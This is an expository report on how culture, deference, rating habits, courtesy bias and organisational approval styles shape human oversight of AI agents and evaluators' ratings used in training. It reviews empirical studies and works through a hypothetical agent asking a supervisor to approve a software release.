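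National culture may still have made the two crews more hesitant. To find out, researchers would have to compare crews from different countries on similar flights, including flights that landed safely. An accident report describes a single crew, so it can't show how a crew from another country would have behaved.

### From superiors to machines

A superior can dismiss a subordinate, whereas software can't. Some researchers nevertheless expect habits of deference to carry over from people to machines. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

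1. People from societies with high power distance are more likely to treat an automated system as an authority.
2. People who treat a system as an authority check it less.
3. Overseers from such societies therefore miss more of the system's errors.

The first premise needs an additional assumption, because an employee who accepts unequal power can let the boss decide while thinking the boss is wrong. Power distance therefore predicts obedience more directly than it predicts deference, and a system that only advises gives no orders to obey. The second premise is plausible, but overseers also skip checks because they are busy or tired, or find checking a nuisance.

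Chien and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 120 students in each of three countries, the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, to supervise five simulated drones. Whenever a drone reached its destination, an automatic target finder coloured the border of a blurred picture red if a target was likely, yellow if uncertain and green if unlikely. In red and yellow pictures, it also drew a box around the suspected target. Students could then attack or declare the scene safe, but they could first click "Check" and wait three seconds for a sharper picture. They received feedback after every decision.

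Red and green signals were right 80 per cent of the time. Yellow signals were right 80 per cent of the time for some students and 20 per cent for the others. Each student completed two ten-minute sessions, and the drones flew twice as fast in one of them.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's power-distance score | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| General trust in automation (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
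| Checks per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Overreliance after the first failure | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The comparison between Turkey and the United States fits the argument's conclusion. Turkey has the highest power distance of the three countries, and its students checked least and followed wrong advice most often. The Taiwanese results don't fit. Taiwan's power distance score lies about two-thirds of the way from the American score to the Turkish one. If behaviour changed linearly with power distance, the Taiwanese students would have made about 0.44 checks per decision, with overreliance of about 0.41. Instead, they checked most often, and their overreliance was almost the same as the Americans'.

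These results give the first premise little support. The Turkish students trusted the target finder least, which we wouldn't expect if they had regarded it as an authority. Chien and colleagues expected the Taiwanese students, as members of a face culture with high power distance, to keep relying on the target finder after it failed. On the decision after the first failure, 65 per cent of the Taiwanese students followed it, compared with 62 per cent of the Turkish and 56 per cent of the American students. Chien and colleagues count this as partial confirmation, but the overall difference between countries wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

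The second premise is no better supported, because the two groups that trusted the system more also checked it more, possibly because the sharper picture came from the same system. An overseer who distrusts an agent may likewise see little point in reading logs it wrote. If so, a lack of checks can reflect distrust as well as deference, and a firm couldn't tell which by counting how often its reviewers open the logs.

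The theory behind the study also allows opposite predictions about monitoring, so either a high or a low rate could count as evidence of a cultural effect. Chien and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people in societies with high power distance monitor authorities less. But they predicted more monitoring in Taiwan, because people in face cultures watch whether others follow the norms, and in Turkey, because members of honour cultures are slower to trust.

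### Accepting errors without deferring

Accepting more wrong advice isn't necessarily a sign of deference. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three overseers review them:

| Overseer | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| More deferential | 78 | 16 | 94 |
| Less able to tell right from wrong | 66 | 14 | 80 |

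A deferential overseer accepts more suggestions, whether right or wrong, while an overseer who has trouble telling them apart accepts more wrong suggestions and rejects more right ones.

The Turkish students resembled the overseer in the last row. The three groups agreed with red and yellow alarms equally often overall, but the Turkish students acted on fewer correct alarms than the other two groups and rejected fewer false alarms than the Americans. This could be because they checked less often and so saw fewer sharp pictures. The gap in checking was clearest for yellow signals, where a check was most useful. The Turkish students made 0.42 checks per decision on these, compared with 0.50 for the Americans and 0.52 for the Taiwanese. The experiment can't confirm that checking less caused the difference, because students chose when to check, and the less skilled ones may also have checked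 less.

The differences between countries are also small and somewhat uncertain. Going by the published test statistics, country accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in both checking and overreliance. The analysis appears to count each student's two sessions as separate observations, which would make the differences look more reliable than they are. The overreliance figure covers the decision right after the first failure, whether or not the target finder was wrong again, so some of the gap could be due to chance if Turkish students happened to receive more wrong signals at that point.

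The target finder's reliability explained 77 per cent of the variation in how often students agreed with red and yellow alarms, compared with 0.3 per cent for country and 1.9 per cent for the drones' speed. Part of this effect is automatic, because a finder that is often wrong gives students more to disagree with. Even so, an employer would learn more about a review desk from the system's error rate than from the reviewers' nationality.

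Chien and colleagues gave the students a questionnaire on their own cultural values but based their predictions about behaviour on country scores. *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory, relates behaviour to individual values instead. Participants judged whether a pattern contained more squares or more diamonds, with or without advice from an AI system that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. People who scored higher on power distance did better with the more accurate system, but they also did better with no AI at all, which deference to a machine can't explain.

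### The authority behind the machine

An AI system may carry the authority of the people who introduced it. If the head of payments chose the agent and praised it to the board, a supervisor who overrules the agent also questions the head's judgment. A supervisor who seems to defer to the agent may therefore be deferring to the head.

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It presented 172 managers in seven countries with a hypothetical strategic decision in which they could draw on AI advice. Managers from culturally tighter countries, which enforce their norms more strictly, relied on the advice more. In those countries, government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. This second result suggests that the AI's authority came partly from the state, since the endorsement doesn't show whether a particular piece of advice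 is correct.

The sample averages only about 25 managers per country. Tightness describes countries rather than individual managers, so the comparison rests on seven cases, and any other difference among those countries could produce the same pattern. The managers described what they would do in an imagined situation. Greater reliance isn't necessarily overreliance, and would be an improvement if the advice was better than the managers' own judgment. Tightness also differs from power distance, although the study links the two by describing the norms of tight cultures as hierarchically defined.

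Shivani Kapania and colleagues described a broader kind of authority in *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"* (2022), based on 32 interviews and 459 survey responses in India. About 79 per cent of survey respondents said they would accept decisions made by AI. The researchers use "AI authority" to mean a recognised power to influence what people do without adequate evidence that the system is capable. They found that it was accompanied by faith in the system, forgiveness of its mistakes, a tendency to blame oneself when it fails, and gratitude for its help.

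Self-blame matters most for oversight. An overseer who assumes that a strange result is her own misunderstanding will not report it as a fault, so the developers will not learn of it. Unlike a first officer who stays silent despite knowing the captain is wrong, she believes there is nothing to report.

The study doesn't show that power distance causes these attitudes. It covers one country, so it can't separate Indian culture from other conditions in India, and most respondents were users of AI, not overseers with a duty to check it. Accepting a machine's decision can be reasonable when the alternative is worse. Someone who expects a loan officer to be biased or to demand a bribe may prefer software, even if it makes more mistakes. People who accept AI decisions in a survey may still check them when they have the time and the means.

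### Knowledge of AI

How much people know about AI is a rival explanation for differences between countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then saw advice, which might be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants were told that this source was either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. Because the researchers recorded first answers, they could see when people changed their answer after seeing advice, which is closer to deference than agreement alone.

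Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. They then estimated how often people at each level of the index changed their answers after AI advice, holding other factors constant.

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
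| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI followed its advice more than people with none, and those with the most background followed it least. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who have learned enough to think they understand AI but can't yet see its limits. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent of the time for those who got none right.

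A country where most people have used AI a little could therefore appear more deferential than one where most people have never used it, even if both had the same power distance. Anyone who compares countries without measuring knowledge of AI could mistake this difference for a cultural one. This problem might affect Chien and colleagues' results, since they recorded how much their students used computers but don't report how much the students knew about automation.

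However, Horowitz and Kahn didn't compare the two explanations directly. They adjusted for average differences between countries but didn't measure culture. In their main model, country, task difficulty, age, education and several other factors together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answer changes. Differences between countries could still be large enough to matter in practice. If people in half the countries changed their answers 18 per cent of the time and people in the other half 28 per cent, country would explain only about 1.4 per cent of the variation, because single yes-or-no decisions vary so much for other reasons.

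Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. Participants also didn't always treat AI as a higher authority than a human. Thoroughly trained analysts persuaded them more often than thoroughly tested algorithms did, but algorithms still in testing persuaded them more often than analysts still in training. Participants may expect an algorithm in testing to perform better than a novice, which would be a belief about competence, not rank.

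### Cadets and language models

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. On the same aircraft task, the cadets were less likely to over-rely on the algorithm and also less likely to reject it when it was right. Armies teach obedience, so we might have expected the cadets to defer to the algorithm more than civilians if habits of deference carried over to machines.

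Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but they don't claim to have proved it. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey, and West Point is selective, so the participants may have differed from the public before any training. They also all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Still, the result counts against the idea that people who work in a strict hierarchy must be uncritical of machines.

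Overruling a system more readily wouldn't always make oversight safer. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

All of these experiments used simple classifications or brief, fixed advice. A language model can explain its answers, apologise and respond to objections, and any of these might make it seem more or less like an authority. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures power distance, checking and missed errors together in people who oversee a current language model.

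Rathi and colleagues' study of overreliance weakly suggests that deference to superiors may not predict deference to machines. Participants relied on strongly worded answers least in French and most in Japanese, even though Hofstede's power-distance score is higher for France (68) than for Japan (54) or Germany (35). But the researchers selected participants by language, so their countries' scores may not describe them.

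## Politeness and scale use in evaluators' ratings

Developers train models on evaluators' ratings, so when evaluators defer or soften a judgment, the effect can reach everyone who uses the model. Suppose the developer of the payments agent wants to know how it should report faults. Two groups of evaluators in different countries rate two versions of a morning report on a scale from 1 (unhelpful) to 5 (very helpful). The blunt version states that the refund module is broken, and the gentle version suggests checking the module again before release. The first group gives the blunt version 4 and the gentle version 2, an average of 3. The second group's average for the two versions is 4.

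The second group may score such reports higher because people in that country value them more, or because they use higher numbers for the same opinion. They may also want to please the person asking, who they believe wrote the gentle version. Or they may be following the client's instructions to reward tact, against their own judgment. The table lists the blunt version's score first in each pair, with the evaluators' own judgment converted to the first group's scale.

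| Explanation | Own judgment | Recorded scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| Different use of the scale | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| Wish to please | 4, 2 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| Client's instructions | 4, 2 | 3, 5 | 4 |

All four explanations produce the same one-point gap between the groups. If the groups use the scale differently, the blunt version still scores higher, so in this example the developer could detect that explanation by looking at the two scores separately. The other three explanations produce identical scores, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. Yet only a difference in values would be a reason to give the two countries different reports.

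### Midpoints, extremes and agreement

*Response style differences in cross-national research* (Harzing, Brown and colleagues, 2012) defines a response style as a tendency to answer systematically regardless of the question's content. Some people prefer the middle of a scale and others prefer its ends. Another response style, called acquiescence, is agreeing with whatever a statement says. An acquiescent evaluator might agree both that an answer is safe and that it could cause harm.

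These habits can change the spread of an evaluator's scores as well as their average. If one evaluator thinks two answers deserve 4 and 2, someone with the same opinions who prefers extremes might record 5 and 1, and someone who prefers the midpoint might record 3 and 3. Subtracting a point from each of the extreme responder's scores would correct the 5 but move the 1 further from 2.

Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995) compared secondary-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoints of rating scales more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the extremes more often than the other three groups. The differences were small and generally didn't change how the countries compared on individual questions. In a 26-country study published in 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing found that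 a country's power distance, collectivism, uncertainty avoidance and average extraversion were all related to its response styles.

In Harzing's study, people also gave more middle answers when the questionnaire was in English and more extreme ones when it was in their native language. One possible reason is cultural accommodation, in which people adjust their answers to the culture they associate with a language. Harzing had tested this hypothesis in 14 countries in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2004). Another possible reason is that people are less sure of themselves in a foreign language. The 2006 results give this second reason some support, because people with better English gave more extreme and fewer middle answers. An evaluator in São Paulo who rates English answers on an English form may therefore seem more moderate than she would in Portuguese.

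Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006) found in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* that national differences in response style changed with the format of the question, so a developer can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment for each country. These differences can also change with the question's subject. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), a post on Harzing's website, reports that people who had studied cross-national differences gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, but not to questions about performance, and suggests that they were more confident about behaviour. A midpoint rating can also be a sincere opinion, so separating style from opinion takes extra evidence, such as every evaluator's ratings of the same fixed cases, known as anchoring vignettes.

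### Courtesy bias in Bangalore

Courtesy bias means giving the answer one thinks will please the person asking. It is related to face, since criticising a product in front of its maker threatens the maker's standing. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured its effect by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws and 200 studied at an elite scientific institute.

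In the first experiment, the interviewer showed each man the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. She said one phone used her new video player, asked for an honest opinion, and asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. One interviewer was a white foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers. The other was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

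| Interviewer and participants | Preferred her phone | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with translator; drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Local; drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign; students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local; students | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 men preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Among drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer, the ratio was 5 to 1. This did not differ significantly from the local interviewer's ratio (*p* = 0.13), but the test left out everyone who correctly saw no difference between the phones. That group made up 44 per cent of the drivers who spoke to the local interviewer and only 16 per cent of those who spoke to the foreign one. When they are included, 70 per cent of those who spoke to the foreign interviewer preferred the interviewer's phone, compared with 38 per cent of those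 who spoke to the local one, a gap unlikely to arise by chance.

For the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer didn't connect herself with either phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad video. When the local interviewer said the bad video ran on her player, 18 preferred it, and when the foreign interviewer said so, 27 did. This time the difference between the interviewers was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad video still rose from 1 to 10 of 50 when the foreign interviewer called it hers.

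The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the larger effect with the foreign interviewer. The drivers saw her as having higher status, and she came with a translator, so they faced two people instead of one. The study also doesn't show that Indians are more courteous than other people, because it has no participants from elsewhere. When psychologists first described participants' tendency to give experimenters the results they seem to want, the participants were American undergraduates. The direction of the effect may also vary. Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted they had lied to interviewers who were strangers because they were suspicious of the strangers' motives.

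Some participants may have believed what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and clearer resolution. The interviewer had already asked for honesty, but that won't help much if people see what they have been led to expect. An evaluator who knows which answer came from the developer's new model could make the same mistake. The effect might be weaker in online rating, where there is usually nobody standing next to the evaluator, but the Bangalore interviews can't show by how much.

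### Instructions from the client

Evaluators who work for a data-labelling company have to satisfy a client. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two such companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, where workers labelled images for computer vision systems. They conducted 24 interviews there and at related firms. When asked what quality meant, people at the companies said, in effect, that it meant doing what the client expects.

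In one project, a team in Buenos Aires had to classify vehicles at a petrol station without a list of categories from the client. The team could have relied on its own judgment, but the analyst in charge of quality described trying "to guess what the client would value the most". A reviewer on the team recalled an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along. Under the distinction drawn earlier, her response was deference and not just obedience, because she gave up her own judgment.

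The founder of the Sofia company said of unclear cases that "we usually obey everything that they say". Her staff sorted photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity for a client whose seven ethnic categories included Japanese, Korean and Latino but nothing for the Middle East, where nearly all of the workers came from. The workers told the researchers that the task was easy, and in most cases they seemed to find the client's labels self-evident. This suggests that instructions can keep workers from forming a private opinion as well as override one they already hold.

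Workers at both companies referred questions upwards instead of settling them among themselves, although one group was Argentine and the other mostly Middle Eastern refugees. Their working conditions offer a simpler explanation for this than power distance does. In Buenos Aires the pay was $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mainly with workers in Venezuela and Argentina, describes instructions that threaten workers with bans or loss of pay. In one task it quotes, workers choose the better of two lists of search suggestions, much as evaluators compare a model's answers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) adds that clients often reject work because their own instructions were unclear, and that workers try to judge from the client's standpoint while knowing little about the client's goals.

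Payment rules can give evaluators from any culture a reason to guess what the client wants instead of giving their own judgment. Suppose a worker earns €0.10 for each label the client accepts and nothing for the rest. If the client accepts 70 per cent of her labels when she gives her own judgment and 90 per cent when she guesses what the client wants, 1,000 labels earn her €70 if she is candid and €90 if she guesses.

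None of this research measured how many labels the pressure changed. Miceli and her co-authors also chose companies with clear hierarchies, where deference would be easiest to find. Sometimes the work requires following the client, for example when evaluators check whether an answer complies with a written policy. It causes problems when a developer wants to learn what people in 20 countries think but pays the evaluators it recruits there to reproduce its head office's opinion.

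### Cultural zones and safety ratings

The largest test of whether evaluators' backgrounds affect safety ratings is the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues. They searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. Only eight qualified. The researchers assigned raters to zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map and fitted a multilevel model, which for graded ratings has the form:

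rating = baseline + zone effect + rater effect + item effect + remaining error

The rater effect accounts for people who are generally strict or lenient, and the item effect accounts for content that nearly everyone considers worse. The question is whether the zone effect improves the predictions, and whether it still does once the model includes age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

| Dataset | What people rated | Drop in rater variance from zone alone | Zone adds to demographics | Culturally sensitive items |
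|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 2.6% | No | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 18.4% | Yes | – |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1.4% | Yes | – |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.6% | Yes | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 1.7% | No | 1 of 9 |
| D3 | Offensive language | 5.2% | Yes | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Toxic language | 0.4% | Yes | 11.1% |
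| Severity | Harmful topics online | 3.3% | Yes | 3.0% |

Zone improved on demographics in six of the eight datasets. One of the exceptions, NLPositionality, had 97 per cent of its raters in a single zone, so it was unlikely to show a difference. D3 was the only dataset in which zone also changed how age and gender affected ratings, but it was also the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone.

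The model shows that zone predicts ratings, but not why. It estimates one effect for each zone, which is the same for every item. Different values would often affect some items more than others, for example by making people stricter about religion but not about violence. If raters in one zone tended to choose higher numbers, that would produce the kind of uniform shift the model estimates. The result in six datasets could therefore reflect a response style, different ideas of what the client wants, or different values.

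The analysis of individual items is better evidence of different values. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and, for each item, estimated the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that exactly one quadrant would call it unsafe. For example, none of eight raters from secular countries high in self-expression found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but all five from traditional countries high in self-expression did. If we assume, before seeing the votes, that every rate of objection is equally likely, the probability that a majority objects is 0.2 per cent in the first quadrant and 98.4 per cent in the second. The probability that a majority objects only in the second is therefore 0.998 × 0.984, or about 98 per cent.

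Roughly 10 per cent of items met the definition when the required probability was above 50 per cent, and about 3 per cent did when it was above 70 per cent. A developer who recruited nobody from the objecting quadrant would probably label the items that met the definition safe.

Chance may account for some of the 10 per cent, because the method allows groups as small as three raters. If two groups of three had identical opinions, and each rater had a one-in-three chance of calling an item unsafe, about 19 per cent of items would still count as culturally sensitive. Most of the datasets have far more raters per item, which makes such chance differences rarer except where opinion is almost evenly divided. Response styles can also inflate the figure. On most graded scales, the researchers treated any rating other than "completely safe" as unsafe, so a group that avoids the ends of a scale would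 seem to object more often.

Calling these items wrongly labelled also assumes that content is unsafe if even one quadrant objects to it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could make models refuse too much or censor legitimate speech.

They also tested whether language models could substitute for the missing raters. They used two models trained for the task, along with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each quadrant's verdict. On D3, the only one of the three test datasets with all four quadrants, none consistently did better than labeling everything unsafe. The trained models were more useful for identifying items on which the quadrants might disagree, which a developer with a limited budget could send to human raters first.

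### What 5 per cent means

The average reduction of about 5 per cent in rater variance, mentioned earlier, fell only to 4.64 per cent when the model already included demographics. Excluding CulturalFrames lowers the 5 per cent average to 3.2 per cent across the other seven datasets. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, which makes it hard to tell whether low ratings reflect stricter raters or worse images.

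A zone, like a country's average score, is a poor guide to an individual. If strictness follows a bell curve and two zones of equal size account for 5 per cent of its variance, a random evaluator from the more lenient zone will be stricter than one from the other zone about 37 per cent of the time. Zone predicts a single rating even less well, because ratings also vary with the item and the rater's reaction to it. These results therefore can't establish that a particular evaluator's "unsafe" means less because of where she was born.

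The same 5 per cent can matter for a large group, because averaging reduces individual differences but not the difference between zones. With 100 evaluators from each zone, the gap between the two averages would be about three times its standard error. A developer who recruits from only one zone may therefore get a different safety standard.

### What pairwise comparison removes

The comparisons used in preference training often avoid scales altogether. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use to trace how raters' biases enter training:

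*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))^)

Here *r* is the score of each answer. If an evaluator would add a point to every score, the difference becomes (*r*(A) + 1) − (*r*(B) + 1), and the two added points cancel. Habits such as preferring the midpoint or the extremes also disappear, because there is no scale to apply them to. In the example of the two reports, a second group that differs only in using higher numbers would choose the blunt version, as the first group does.

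Under any of the other three explanations, the second group would choose the gentle version. If they choose it because their values differ, the comparison records a real disagreement, but the reward model may still fail to reflect it. Suppose one group prefers the blunt version 70 per cent of the time and the other prefers the gentle version just as often. With equal numbers from each group, the blunt version wins half of the comparisons, and the reward model learns that the two versions are equally good, although neither group thinks so.

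Pairwise comparison doesn't remove courtesy bias, because the bias favours one answer over the other. The men in Bangalore were making a pairwise choice and were still affected. Suppose all evaluators would otherwise prefer the blunt report 70 per cent of the time, but a quarter of them always choose the gentle one because they think the client wrote it. The blunt report then wins only 52.5 per cent of comparisons, and its lead in the reward model's score falls from 0.85 to 0.10. Collecting more comparisons makes the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain, independent errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction doesn't. They write about stress among raters, for which they offer a hypothesis and no new data, but their argument applies to any shared bias, including bias from the client's instructions,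 which every evaluator on a project receives.

Evaluators may also disagree about what "better" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each person may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal the disagreement. Other evaluators have no settled opinion and answer because the task requires it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That is larger than the share of culturally sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues found, although the two figures measure different things.

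Differences in scale use can also affect comparisons. If a form asks whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better, evaluators who avoid extremes will choose "slightly" more often. A comparison also can't show whether either answer is good enough. Evaluators may agree that the blunt report is clearer than the gentle one when both would leave a supervisor unsure whether to stop the release. To find out whether an answer is good enough, the developer has to ask for an absolute judgment, which is again subject to differences in scale use.

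## Who decides: individual, hierarchical and consensus approval

An approval given to an AI agent takes effect at once, whereas an evaluator's rating may change a model weeks later, after more training. It therefore matters whether the person who answers the agent has the authority to decide alone, and organisations differ on this. A group's decision-making style is its usual practice on who may decide, whom they must consult first, and how to interpret silence.

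| Style | Who may decide | Whom they consult first | What silence usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | The person in charge of the task | Nobody, unless she wants advice | She hasn't decided |
| Approval by rank | A manager senior enough for the money or risk involved | The people below, who pass the request up | From the manager, no decision yet; from a junior, compliance but not necessarily agreement |
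| Consensus | Everyone the decision affects, with a senior manager confirming it | Each of them, often in private | During the consultation, nothing; afterwards, assent |

Many organisations mix these styles. For *A Grounded Theory Approach to Decision Making Processes of Japanese Multinational Corporations* (2005), Yamazaki interviewed 20 managers at eight Japanese-owned manufacturers in Ohio. One person could settle a small problem within a single department. An American vice president recalled telling a subordinate with a trivial question, "you're the manager, you do it." Problems that crossed departments went to meetings, which took up about eight of one American manager's eleven working hours.

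### Nemawashi and ringi

Japan's best-known consensus procedure has an informal part and a formal part. *Nemawashi* literally means digging around a tree's roots before moving it, and in business it means sounding people out privately before an official decision. *Ringi* is the formal approval that follows. Pudelko, in *Decision making in Japanese companies*, describes how large firms combined them from the 1980s to the early 1990s:

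1. Perhaps three junior managers collect the views of every manager the decision affects, sometimes as many as 80 people. At this stage, people can raise doubts without committing themselves.
2. The juniors draft a proposal and take it round. If it meets with rejection, they replace it and start again.
3. Once they have a consensus, they write a formal document, which travels from the lowest-ranking manager to the highest. Each manager stamps it with a personal seal.
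4. The president adds the last seal, which makes the decision official.

A manager's seal means that he considers his opinion heard and will support the decision, even if he would have chosen differently. The formal meeting usually only confirms what people have already settled. Open criticism there would come across as a personal attack, and going back on a private agreement would be a betrayal.

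Other countries also have consensus procedures, but they work differently. *Comprehensiveness versus pragmatism* (Keizer, Benders and Noorderhaven, 2007) compared the views of Japanese and Dutch managers who dealt with each other's companies. The Japanese managers wanted fuller agreement and a more orderly sequence of steps, and each group thought its own process was less hierarchical. According to Rudlin Consulting's *Everyone has responsibility, but nobody can take responsibility*, the Dutch debate issues in the meeting, and someone decides if they still disagree. A quiet Japanese meeting may therefore mean that people raised their objections privately beforehand, while a Dutch manager who stays quiet may have missed the main chance to object.

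Japanese practice has also changed. In a survey Pudelko published in 2000, heads of human resources at large Japanese companies placed their firms slightly closer to top-down than to bottom-up decision-making. They still described decisions as more collective than their American and German counterparts did.

### A yes or no within ten minutes

Suppose the refund test has failed in 14 of 200 runs. At 8:50 the payments agent reports this to one named supervisor and asks her to approve or reject the 9:00 release. The evidence on approval styles comes from human organisations, so applying it to an AI agent is reasoning by analogy.

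If the supervisor may decide alone, she can answer within a minute, but nobody else can answer for her when she is away from her desk.

Under approval by rank, she may have to forward the request to the head of payments. If he is on a train and replies at 9:20, his approval comes too late. He may also reply at once but approve her summary without opening the logs, while she assumes that he will check them. In that case his approval is a formality, even though the record lists two reviewers.

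Under consensus, the person the agent asks can't approve the release without committing accounts, customer service and engineering to a risk they haven't heard about, or stop it without overturning what they all agreed to. She starts telephoning them, and the agent gets no reply. Naming one person in the message doesn't give her the authority to decide. In some of the firms Yamazaki visited, managers kept job descriptions general so that responsibilities would overlap, which encouraged people to settle problems together.

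She could also say yes because everyone agreed to the release last Thursday. Some companies call the ringi document a "request for approval", according to Japan Intercultural Consulting's *How do the Japanese put in their two cents*. A supervisor used to such documents might take the agent's message as a request for formal approval of something already agreed. Her yes would then confirm a decision made before the test failed, but the agent would record it as her judgment on the 14 failures.

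The number of people who have to answer also affects how long the agent waits. If each person is available within ten minutes 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent gets every answer it needs in that time in 80 per cent of cases when one person must approve, 64 per cent when two levels of management must, and 33 per cent when five colleagues must. But if any one of the five may stop the release, at least one will be available within ten minutes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Requiring consensus to go ahead therefore slows approval, but it doesn't slow stopping unless that also requires consensus.

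Adding approvers doesn't always add scrutiny. Pudelko warns that in group decisions, everyone may believe that someone else has the final responsibility. Suppose a reviewer who knows she is the only one finds a fault 40 per cent of the time, while each of five reviewers who rely on the others finds it 10 per cent of the time. If their chances are independent, at least one of the five finds it 41 per cent of the time, barely more often than the single reviewer.

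### When nobody answers

If nobody has replied by nine o'clock, the agent needs a rule for silence. Treating silence as consent is safe only if people who object say so. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 requests and objects to ten of them. She approves 60 of the other 90 and doesn't get round to answering the remaining 30. If she voices all ten objections, none of her 30 silences is an objection. If she voices only two, she is silent 38 times, and eight of those silences, or 21 per cent, are objections.

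In the refund example, waiting was worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above 2 per cent. If just one in five of her unspoken objections concerned such a fault, the chance of one after her silence would be about 4 per cent, so the agent should wait.

Pudelko reports that employees with a minority opinion tend to keep quiet to preserve harmony. Nemawashi gives them an earlier, private chance to object. If an AI agent instead posts a single request in a team-wide channel, they don't get that chance, so the agent has less reason to treat their silence as agreement. Silence is also harder to follow up on than an indirect refusal, because it gives the agent no wording to ask about.

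### Toyota's andon cord

Companies that decide by consensus can still stop things quickly, as Toyota's assembly lines show. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights up the workstation's number on a signboard called an andon. Workers don't have to consult anyone first, and Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) says they should pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem.

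When someone pulls the cord, the line usually keeps running to a fixed position at the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds later (Lean Blog, 2026). If the team leader helps solve the problem before then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving; otherwise it stops. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the delay gives the supervisor time to act and keeps the workstations in step if the line halts.

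If the team leader doesn't respond, the line stops. Not responding has the opposite effect if the release goes ahead unless someone refuses before the agent's ten-minute deadline.

The cord also depends on someone being free to answer it. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes a team leader's job as being available for calls rather than making parts every second. Between calls, the leader investigates what caused the earlier ones. A supervisor who is in meetings all morning can't respond to an agent this way, whatever her culture.

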